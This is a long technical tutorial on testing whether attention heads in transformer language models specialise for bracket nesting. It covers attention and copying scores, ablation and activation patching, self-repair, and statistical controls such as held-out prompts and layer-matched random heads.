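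Position is a more serious alternative explanation. In `(())))` the running difference is 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, so the violations are the last two brackets, and a head whose attention rises towards the end of the string passes. There are 19 strings of six brackets that have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and contain both violating and non-violating positions. A head with steadily rising attention passes 10 of them, while random weights would pass about four on average. Ten is still short of 80 per cent, but it is well above the average for random weights, so the researcher should also run the test on imaginary heads that follow position alone.

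A head can also qualify even if it attends to the violations in one string and avoids them in the next. Correctly nested strings have no violations, so the test doesn't measure how a head treats correct nesting.

### Agreement with grammatical relations

For natural text, researchers usually score a head by the share of annotated grammatical relations for which its largest attention weight links the two words, as Clark and colleagues did for BERT. When a word has several tokens, researchers first sum the weights to the target word's tokens and average over the source word's tokens.

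The baseline for a head's score should be the score of the best fixed-distance rule on the same pairs. In BERT, the best head for noun compounds did no better than this baseline.

Without that baseline, a high score is hard to interpret. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) scored the heads of three pretrained language models on single dependency relations and on short chains of them. One chain connects a noun to the preposition of the phrase that modifies it, such as "head" and "of" in "the head of an investment firm". The best head in each model recovered 76.4 per cent of these pairs in GPT-2 XL, 78.8 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 82.9 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

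Sashida and colleagues then dropped all pairs of neighbouring words, which left 1,022 of the 6,883 pairs. Because about 85 per cent of the original pairs were neighbours, a rule that always picks the previous word would have beaten the best head in all three models. On the remaining pairs, GPT-2 XL's best score fell to 37.3 per cent.

The baseline doesn't explain the scores for every relation. For the relation between a verb and the preposition of its phrase, such as "sat" and "on" in "He sat on the chair", about 48 per cent of pairs were neighbours, and GPT-2 XL's best head scored 71.1. It still scored 56.6 with neighbouring pairs excluded. Some of that score may come from words two or three places apart, since the exclusion only removes pairs one place apart.

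Attention to the first token is a problem here too, because a head with 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.4 on the right word gets no credit. One can exclude the first token before choosing the largest weight, as long as the baseline excludes the same pairs.

To measure nesting, the researcher would still need to compute the score separately for main clauses and embedded clauses, with the distance between the two words held constant, and look for a difference.

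### The difference in attention between matched prompts

Comparing matched prompt pairs cancels out many of these tendencies. The researcher measures the attention from the last token to the correct bracket in each prompt, subtracts the sequential value from the nested one, and averages the differences over all pairs. A head that follows position alone should score close to zero, provided the positions match.

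But a head that tracks the stack top also gets about zero, while the recency head stands out. Made-up weights for the pair `x x ( [ ] x` and `[ ] ( x x x` suggest a better way to rank the heads:

| Head | Weight on `(`, nested | Weight on `(`, sequential | Difference | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the stack top | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Follows the latest opening bracket | 0.10 | 0.65 | −0.55 | 0.10 |
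| Attends evenly | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Ranking heads by the lower of the two weights puts the stack-top head first, which is usually what the researcher wants. A large difference between the two weights is still worth recording, because it shows that a head's behaviour changes with nesting, correctly or not.

Zero is also too low a chance level, because almost any edit to a prompt changes some attention weights. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, for example, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

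Replacing Ivory Coast with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so most of the fall occurs with almost any replacement. The fair way to measure the effect of the country matching the topic is therefore to compare Zambia's 0.08 with that median. The equivalent baseline for nesting is a set of edits that change the prompt by the same amount without changing which brackets are nested.

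### Copying scores

A researcher can learn what information a head moves by studying its output-value circuit directly, without running any prompts. The researcher multiplies the embedding matrix (which turns a token into a vector) by the head's value and output matrices, and then by the unembedding matrix (which turns a vector into scores for the next token). Each entry in the resulting table is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next token.

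The copying score summarises this table by its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain mixtures of tokens:

$$\text{copying score}=\frac{\sum_k \text{Re}(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

A positive eigenvalue belongs to a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits. If the eigenvalues were 3, 1 and −1, the copying score would be 3/5. The score is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix, whose eigenvalues scatter evenly around zero. The other heads in the same model are a better comparison than a random matrix, since training may push many heads' copying scores away from zero.

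A head that closes brackets should raise the score of `)` when it attends to `(`. It could do this perfectly with a copying score of zero, so the researcher should instead look up the table's entry for `(` and `)` and compare it with the entry for `(` and a wrong partner, such as `]`. The table also leaves out whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so it is less reliable for heads late in the model.

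Such numbers can be convincing. In a 2026 example, Ameya Panchal trained a small character-level transformer on texts by Nietzsche. The highest copying score among its 24 heads was 0.615, for a head in the last block, and the next highest was 0.35. That head's table entry for attending to `(` and predicting `)` was 0.556, meaning that when it attended to an opening bracket, it made a closing one more likely.

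Panchal then checked where the head attends, using a handful of handwritten strings. The most informative was `A (B (C) D`, in which the first bracket is still open but the second has been closed. A head that matches brackets should attend to the first, but this head attended slightly more to the second. Panchal also compared a string with an unclosed bracket to one in which the bracket had been closed, and the head again attended to the latest bracket, whether or not it was still open.

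Panchal had earlier suspected that the head handled quotation marks, which had the largest self-copying entry (0.594), but that idea also failed. When "dog" replaced "cat" in a prompt, the head's attention moved from "a" to "o", the letter that had followed the current letter earlier in the prompt, as an induction head's attention would.

The output-value circuit was therefore suitable for closing brackets, but the query-key circuit didn't direct attention to the right brackets. Our exact description of the head's attention is tentative, because there were so few test strings and some weights were nearly tied. But a head that tracked open brackets should have handled `A (B (C) D` easily.

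Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred several times, some induction heads attend to what followed its most recent occurrence and others to what followed its first. In text full of brackets, a preference for the most recent occurrence could easily be mistaken for attention to the top of the stack, so this mistake may be common.

### The refined local learning coefficient

Another score comes from the way a model's loss (its average prediction error) reacts to small changes in the weights. If a head's weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss, they need little information to specify, and the head is simple in that sense. The local learning coefficient estimates this complexity. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, refined it so that only one head's weights vary,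 and so that the loss can come from any chosen set of texts:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss of the model as trained, and $\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]$ is the average loss over many nearby settings of the head's weights, sampled so that settings with low loss come up more often. *n* is the number of text samples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The values have no natural chance level. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the values, and trust only the resulting ranking of the heads.

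They computed the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model with 16 heads. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules ended up with lower values than heads that had memorised many common phrases. The curves over training fell into clusters that matched the heads' functions.

The heads' job labels came from a separate procedure, however, so the coefficient can't be credited with discovering the bracket heads. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and sorted these by type. For one second-layer head, 98 per cent of them were closing brackets whose contents were properly nested. Two more heads got the bracket label with 43.2 and 23.4 per cent, because each head was labelled with its most common token type.

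The "bracket" category was also broad, and included quotation marks, "neither ... nor" and even "Why ... ?". The 43.2 per cent head dealt mainly with these. Induction heads also had low coefficients, so a low value suggests a simple rule but doesn't identify which one.

On synthetic sentences with parentheses, removing the 98 per cent head's contribution raised the loss sharply. The researchers then disturbed only the input that this head receives from the phrase-memorising heads in the first layer. By the end of training, this hurt predictions when the parentheses were nested but had little effect when they weren't. So the head seems to match brackets in general, but to depend on input from the first layer to handle nesting.

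Wang and colleagues found two induction heads with nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When they removed each head in turn, the one with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Researchers could make the same comparison for nesting by using nested and flat versions of the same text. However, the method needs careful tuning, and Wang and colleagues could not confidently cluster the heads without following them throughout training.

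### Viewing the head on ordinary text

Scores that use prompts cover only the text that the researcher chose, and a head may do something quite different most of the time. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows how a head behaves across a broad sample of text, and used it to re-examine two heads that earlier work had explained using narrow tasks.

One early-layer head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text it also attends between the two tokens of a year, from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the pieces of a long word, from "ability" to "interpret". A test built from line breaks would show only one of these three unrelated behaviours. The description of the year behaviour was also incomplete, because when the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000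 to 1986.

The other head picks out the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It appears to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, such as a name in a dialogue or a label in a classification task. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behaviour but are not fully convinced, since they looked at only a few examples.

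A head that responds to nesting may have several unrelated functions, including tracking nesting, or nesting may be one instance of a broader function, such as returning to anything earlier in the text that is still incomplete. In the second case, the head would respond to nested prompts because of that broader function, so it would be wrong to say that it specialises in nesting.

The head from the Zambia example shows that a pattern found on constructed prompts may not hold in ordinary text. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

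The later head attended to "a" because of what an earlier head had stored there. The earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at that position. The later head was reading this information, and the word "a" itself was irrelevant. The same could happen with brackets. If an earlier layer stores the depth at a filler token, a head that reads the depth will attend to the filler, and a score based on attention to brackets will miss that head.

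Ordinary text can also reveal matches that look structural. Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match loosely. One links line endings that rhyme, and others link the first item of one list to the first item of another. Such a head might do well on nested prompts that share a template with the preceding worked examples, simply by finding the corresponding place in an earlier one.

Researchers can now make such checks without access to a closed model. Anthropic's open code, *headvis*, displays a head's top-activating sequences beside its induction score, previous-token score and other measures. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version on the website Neuronpedia that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The open code doesn't let users enter their own text, so matched prompts still need separate code. Strong activations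 are only part of a head's behaviour, so it makes sense to look at a random sample of passages too, including some with brackets or embedded clauses on which the head does nothing.

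## Intervening on a head: ablation, patching and cutting one attention link

A high score suggests that a head is suited to a job, but the model may not rely on the head to do it. Researchers test this by changing the head's activity while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. The methods differ in what they replace the head's normal activity with, which determines how to interpret a change in the output.

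### Where to remove a head

The researcher has to remove a head before the output projection, because the projection mixes the head's contribution with those of the other heads in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two heads, and each outputs the single number 1, so the outputs placed side by side are (1, 1). The projection has one row per head, (1, 2) for head 1 and (3, 4) for head 2, so the layer writes (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6) to the residual stream.

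Setting head 1's output to zero before the projection leaves (3, 4), which is head 2's contribution. Zeroing the first channel of the layer's output instead leaves (0, 6), which doesn't match removing either head, since removing head 2 would leave (1, 2). Getting (0, 6) by scaling the heads would require multiplying head 1's output by 9 and head 2's by −3.

The mistake is easy to make because the code still runs. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads have 64 channels each, 768 in total, and the residual stream also has 768. Code can therefore select a block of 64 channels before or after the projection, but the block belongs to one head only before it. Ablating after the projection measurably changes the results in GPT-2.

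### Replacing everything the head writes

Zero ablation sets the head's entire output to zero, including any part that is the same for every prompt. Later layers may depend on that constant part, so the model can get worse for reasons unrelated to nesting. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that there is nothing special about an activation of zero.

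Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes only the part that varies between them. If the prompts are all nested, the average keeps whatever the head writes on every nested prompt, which may be the signal the researcher wants to remove. Averaging over equal numbers of nested and sequential prompts avoids this.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt. If that prompt is unrelated text, the replacement removes nearly all information about the current prompt, but it is still an output the head really produces. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that researchers disagree about which replacement to use, and propose the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

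### Changing where the head attends

A researcher can also change only a head's attention weights and keep its values. Forcing uniform attention gives every available token the same weight, which is 1/(*i* + 1) at position *i*, counting from zero. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses this method and calls it mean ablation, although the average is over the positions in one prompt rather than over many prompts. The head still moves information from earlier tokens, but it no longer selects among them. It also loses any preference for particular positions, so an effect could come from the loss of attention to the previous token.

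Cutting a single link is more precise. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a method called attention knockout, which sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight on that link becomes zero, and the softmax raises the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. If the cut weight was $a_{ic}$, every other weight becomes

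$$a'_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ic}}$$

Here are invented weights for the last token of `x x ( [ ] x`, where `(` is the stack top:

| | Weight on `(` | Weight on `[` | Weight on all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Uniform attention | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Link to `(` cut before the softmax | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Contribution of `(` dropped after the softmax | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

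Cutting the link before the softmax removes the information about `(`, but it also multiplies the weight on `[`, the wrong bracket, by 2.5. The model might fail for either reason. Dropping the contribution of `(` after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so comparing the two results helps separate these explanations.

The two cuts can give quite different results. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared them on the start token in a model that controls a robot. On average, masking before the softmax changed the attention layer's output more than the other cut did, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting states. The size of the change at the head is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's final output.

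Geva and colleagues cut the link in every head across several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject of a factual statement in this way lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. To support a claim about one head, a researcher has to cut the link in that head only, and the effect will usually be smaller because other heads can still attend to the same token.

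### Activation patching between matched prompts

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the model on a destination prompt as a baseline. Next, the researcher runs the destination prompt again, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If the answer moves towards the model's answer to the source prompt, the head's output carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

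The bracket pair `x x ( [ ] x` and `[ ] ( x x x` is not ideal for this, because the answer to both is `)`. A patch between them can make the model more or less sure, but there is no other answer for the output to move towards. It works better to swap the bracket types and keep the nesting the same:

| | Source | Answer | Destination | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | `x x [ ( ) x` | `]` | `x x ( [ ] x` | `)` |
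| Sequential | `( ) [ x x x` | `]` | `[ ] ( x x x` | `)` |

The researcher patches the head within each row and measures how far the output moves from `)` towards `]`. The head's selectivity is the movement in the nested row minus the movement in the sequential row. This design also detects a head that always attends to the latest opening bracket. In the nested source prompt, that bracket is `(`, so the patch would push the output towards `)` instead of `]`.

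Researchers can patch in two directions. In noising, they patch activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt and look for patches that break the right answer. Denoising does the reverse, and they look for patches that restore the right answer. Noising tests whether the head's normal output is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient in that setting. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the results can differ. If the model needs two heads together, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either head is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting one has no effect.

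Denoising also tends to favour late heads, because the output saved from a late head on the clean prompt already includes the results of the earlier heads it depends on. In the two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues, restoring the second-layer head could repair the answer even if the depth from the first layer was still corrupted.

Some older studies made the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with swapping in similar tokens and found that the two methods picked out different heads in GPT-2 small. With noise, one early head seemed to harm a task it normally helps, probably because the noise disrupted its attention. The paper recommends swapping tokens, as matched prompts do.

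### The indirect effect and its shortcut

The effect of patching a head on one pair of prompts is

$$\text{IE}=M\big(x \mid h\leftarrow h(x')\big)-M(x)$$

$x$ is the destination prompt, $x'$ is the source prompt, $h$ is the head's output and $M$ is the quantity measured in the model's output. The bar and arrow mean that the model runs on $x$, but with the head's output replaced by its output on $x'$. Researchers call this the indirect effect because it is the part of the prompt change's effect that passes through the head.

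Exact patching takes one extra run per head, or 1,200 for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 XL. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed as a faster substitute, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}=\big(h(x')-h(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=h(x)}$$

The gradient gives the rate at which $M$ changes for a very small change in the head's output, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to $h(x')$.

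Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) showed in *AtP* that this assumption fails badly for patches to queries and keys when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the correct token's score is higher by 6. That token's attention weight is 0.998, and small changes in the score barely affect it. If a patch lowers the score by 8, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts 0.98. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the stack top is saturated in this way. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

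A weight close to zero causes the same problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Gradients taken halfway between the two activations gave estimates much closer to the exact effects.

Kramár and colleagues describe another failure. A head may raise the right answer's score directly and lower it by nearly the same amount through later components. A slight error in estimating either effect can then make the total effect look like zero.

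More recently, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. Most of it came from the way later layers respond to the patch. They propose a reliability score:

$$R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\widehat{\text{IE}}|}$$

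Here δ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, so $R$ compares the curvature that the estimate ignores with the estimate itself. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

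One example is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, the previous-token head that Vig and Belinkov had found. On a task about names, exact patching ranked it seventh, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 clearly indicated that the estimate was unreliable, and adding the curvature term moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same correction more than doubled the error on that task because the change in activations was too large for the correction to work. Splitting the correction into five steps fixed this.

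Attribution patching is therefore useful for making a shortlist of heads, which should then be checked by exact patching. This check catches heads whose estimated effects are too high, but not heads that were wrongly left off the shortlist, so patching a random sample of the rest is also worthwhile.

### Choosing what to measure

A model gives each candidate next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token scores higher than the alternatives. The log-probability of the right token varies continuously. The logit difference is the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. For the bracket prompts, the wrong token should be the bracket that the rival rule predicts, which is `]` when the answer is `)`.

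These measures can disagree about whether a head is selective for nesting. Suppose a head adds exactly 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, and only the two closing brackets are possible. The sequential prompt is easy, the nested prompt is hard, and the model already gets the deeply nested prompt wrong:

| | Sequential | Nested | Deeply nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with the head | 6 | 1 | −5 |
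| Logit difference without it | 4 | −1 | −7 |
| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Fall in probability | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The head does the same thing in all three prompts, but measuring only accuracy makes it look essential for nesting and irrelevant otherwise. The sequential prompt has a ceiling effect, because the model gives the correct answer such a high probability that removing the head barely changes it. The deeply nested prompt has a floor effect in accuracy and probability, because the model's answer is already wrong with the head intact. Log-probability avoids the floor effect but not the ceiling effect. Nested prompts are usually harder than sequential ones, so ignoring these effects tends to make a head look selective for nesting when it isn't.

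Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because heads add to the residual stream and so contribute roughly fixed amounts to the logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers it to counting flipped answers. But the logit difference can rise because a patch damages the model. In denoising, the corrupted run starts with a high logit for the wrong answer, and anything that makes the output more random lowers that logit. Recording the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose.

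Dividing the change in logit difference by its baseline can reintroduce the difficulty problem. In the example, a fall of 2 is 33 per cent of the baseline on the sequential prompt and 200 per cent on the nested one. A report should give the raw change as well as any percentage.

Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small using swapped tokens, they found both known heads of this kind with logit difference but only one with probability. With either measure, they found only one of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer. A negative result from patching one head at a time is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

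### When later components compensate

A head can also matter a great deal and still show a small effect because later components make up for its removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

DE is the head's direct effect, or how much its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

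The evidence on the size of self-repair is mostly older and comes from small models. In 2022, researchers noticed that when they ablated the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a 2023 study of whole layers found that self-repair made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Rushing and Nanda later resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the percentage was not fixed. Even for one head, the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

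Some of this compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and normalisation scales everything up by 2 per cent. Removing the head lowers the logit to 14.5, and the scaling raises it to 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

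Another part comes from later components that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Whether the head's role is 1.0 or 0.3 depends on the question being asked.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition explains self-repair generally. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and gradually changed the activity of important components instead of deleting it. Of 81 later units that these components could affect, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. In the name task on GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the original signal. Normalisation explained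 at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked.

This is good evidence that much apparent repair is opposition that was already present. It doesn't yet show that all apparent repair is, because the large models did only one task and the units came from a set chosen for their links to words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports more mixed results in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information, the contribution of opposing heads fell almost to zero and the net contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct path from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response.

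Self-repair is a particular problem for claims about nesting because it may differ between nested and sequential prompts. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on both would look selective for nesting if later components repaired 0.3 of the loss on sequential prompts and none on nested ones.

Several choices reduce the problem:

- **Avoid zero ablation.** In Rushing and Nanda's test of one Pythia-160M head, normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on all the tokens they examined after zero ablation, compared with 91 per cent after resampling. Freezing the normalisation factor at its original value removes this part altogether.
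- **Measure the direct effect separately.** Path patching sends a patch along one chosen route, such as straight from the head to the output, so later components can't respond. But it also leaves out any useful work the head does through later heads, which may be most of its work if nesting requires several layers.
- **Remove heads together.** *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose joint removal pushed the probability of a chosen answer above 0.5. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, no head had this effect alone. The search kept only heads that each set needed, which partly explains the result, but testing heads one by one would still have missed these sets.
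- **Change the head gradually.** Ahmad and colleagues move an activation along a scale on which 1 is its value on the original prompt, −1 its value on the matched prompt and 0 the midpoint. If the two values are 5 and 4, zero ablation lands at −9, far outside the range between the prompts. A series of small steps shows whether the output changes smoothly.

### What each intervention can support

The table gives the most that a clear effect can support before any comparison with matched sequential prompts or other heads.

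| Intervention | What it removes or changes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Everything the head writes | The output depends on the head, perhaps only on a constant part |
| Mean ablation | Whatever varies among the averaged prompts | The output depends on information that differs between those prompts |
| Resampling from unrelated text | Nearly all information about the current prompt | The output depends on what the head carries about this prompt |
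| Uniform attention | The head's choice of tokens, including preferences for position | It matters where the head attends |
| Cutting one link | One attention weight, while the others grow | The head's attention to that token matters, if cutting an equally strong link elsewhere does less |
| Noising patch | The difference between two prompts, in a clean run | The head's normal output is necessary for the answer |
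| Denoising patch | The same difference, in a corrupted run | Restoring the head's output is enough to recover the answer in that setting |
| Path patching | One route out of the head | The head affects the output through that route |
| Attribution patching | Nothing; it estimates a patch's effect | The head is worth testing by exact patching |

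## Control heads, held-out prompts and the statistics of searching many heads

Removing almost any head changes a model's output slightly, and in a search of 144 heads, the one with the largest measured effect ranks first partly by chance. To test whether the effect reflects specialisation for nesting, the researcher repeats the intervention on new prompts, other heads and other tasks, and repeats the analysis on an untrained network.

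### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing on another

Suppose no head in GPT-2 small matters for nesting, so the measured effects differ from zero only by chance. The largest of the 144 heads' effects will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, and the five largest will average about 2.2. Testing those five heads on the same prompts would give a small p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect), even though their effects would average zero on new prompts.

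Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. It can also make something look selective when it isn't. In a simulation by the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, the analysis selected a brain region because it responded more in condition A than in condition D. On the same data, the region also seemed to respond more in A than in B (p < 0.01), although the simulated difference was zero. Independent data did not show this distortion. Choosing heads by their effect on nested prompts carries the same risk. Chance inflates the chosen heads' nested effect but not their sequential effect, so they look selective.

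The researcher should therefore split the prompts before measuring anything, choose heads using one part, and test them on the rest (the held-out prompts). Both prompts in a matched pair should go in the same part. If both parts use the same template, the test only measures whether the result holds for new words.

*ObserverBench* (2026) used a stricter version, with every step fixed in advance. It first ranked 784 heads by how much more they attended to a target value than to distractors. It then ablated the top 32 one at a time on a second set of prompts and kept eight. On a third set of 256 prompts, removing the eight heads did much more damage than removing matched control heads. Most heads never need an ablation under this design, and the final test still uses prompts that played no part in selecting the heads.

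### Random heads and heads from the same layers

An effect on held-out prompts is real, but other heads may have effects just as large. The simplest check is to draw many random sets with the same number of heads and make the same measurement on each. If *k* of *B* random sets do at least as well as the candidates, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The added ones count the candidates as one of the draws, so *p* can never be zero.

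A single random set of heads is not enough of a control, because results can vary widely between random sets. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested heads that supposedly direct a vision-language model to the relevant part of an image. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one photo in a grid of four, and measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the right photo than to a wrong one. The twelve sets chosen by attention scores scored between −0.30 and 0.17 on this measure. Random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and no chosen set clearly beat its own random sets. Two earlier papers on such heads had each used a single random draw, so the same candidates could have looked excellent or useless depending on the draw.

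Removing an early head can damage the output whatever the task, because early heads feed every later layer. A layer-matched control therefore removes a different head from the same layer in place of each candidate. Some layers don't have enough non-candidate heads for this. The largest ablation in *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 512 heads, including most of the heads in some late layers, so the controls for those layers had to include some candidates.

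A claim about a single head has a more serious problem, because a head in GPT-2 small has only 11 others in its layer to compare it with. Even if its effect is the largest of the 12, the chance of that happening at random is 1/12, or 0.083. Drawing a control head from the layer 1,000 times and applying the formula would give p = 0.001, but those draws repeat the same 11 heads. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, which lowers the smallest possible p-value only to 0.04. The researcher can widen the comparison to neighbouring layers, or get the p-value from variation between prompts, as the permutation test below does.

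Controls can also match the candidates on properties other than layer. *ObserverBench* matched its controls on output size and on how specifically they attended, without looking at the effect of removing them. Kadir and Sonntag also tested the 100 heads that attended most to the image as controls. Blocking those heads from attending to the image had no measurable effect on the model's answers, while blocking the best candidates had a clear effect. For nesting, the equivalent control is a set of heads that attend strongly to brackets but not to the stack top.

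### An unrelated task

Candidate heads can affect the target task more than layer-matched heads do and still be important for everything the model does. Testing them on a second task can reveal this. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that help Mistral-7B produce country names. They chose heads using training questions, reversed the sign of those heads' outputs, and measured performance on separate test questions, some with a country as the answer and some without.

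Reversing eight or more heads noticeably hurt performance on the country questions, while performance on the other questions declined more slowly. Reversing ten random sets of heads, matched by layer and excluding the candidates, had little effect on either. Basile and colleagues also tried a simpler method, choosing heads by how strongly their output favoured country names when converted directly into token scores. Reversing those heads hurt performance on both kinds of question equally. Without the other questions, both methods would have seemed to find heads specialised for countries.

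Task specificity is the candidate heads' effect on the target task minus their effect on an unrelated task. The researcher computes the same difference for control heads. For nesting, the unrelated task might be copying a word from earlier in the prompt. This would identify a head that the model needs for any text, but the researcher needs the matched sequential prompts to identify a head that handles brackets in general.

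### Selectivity when nested prompts are harder

Selectivity is a difference of two differences. If $N$ and $S$ are the average logit differences on nested and sequential prompts, then

$$\text{selectivity}=(N_{\text{intact}}-N_{\text{ablated}})-(S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{ablated}})$$

Suppose removing the candidate lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.8 on nested prompts and from 5.0 to 4.6 on sequential ones. Its selectivity is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which seems substantial. But the other heads in its layer might show the same tendency:

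| | Fall on nested prompts | Fall on sequential prompts | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average of the other heads in its layer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In this invented example, only 0.3 of the 0.8 is specific to the candidate head. The other 0.5 could arise because nested prompts are harder and so more sensitive to any disturbance.

Real models show something similar across tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by about 6 per cent on average on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but by only 0.5 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These two figures alone could make the random heads look specialised for mathematics. The GSM8K figure was very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so a single draw could look even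 more selective. Removing the five heads chosen for GSM8K lowered the score by about 41 per cent, so strong specialisation can stand out from this background.

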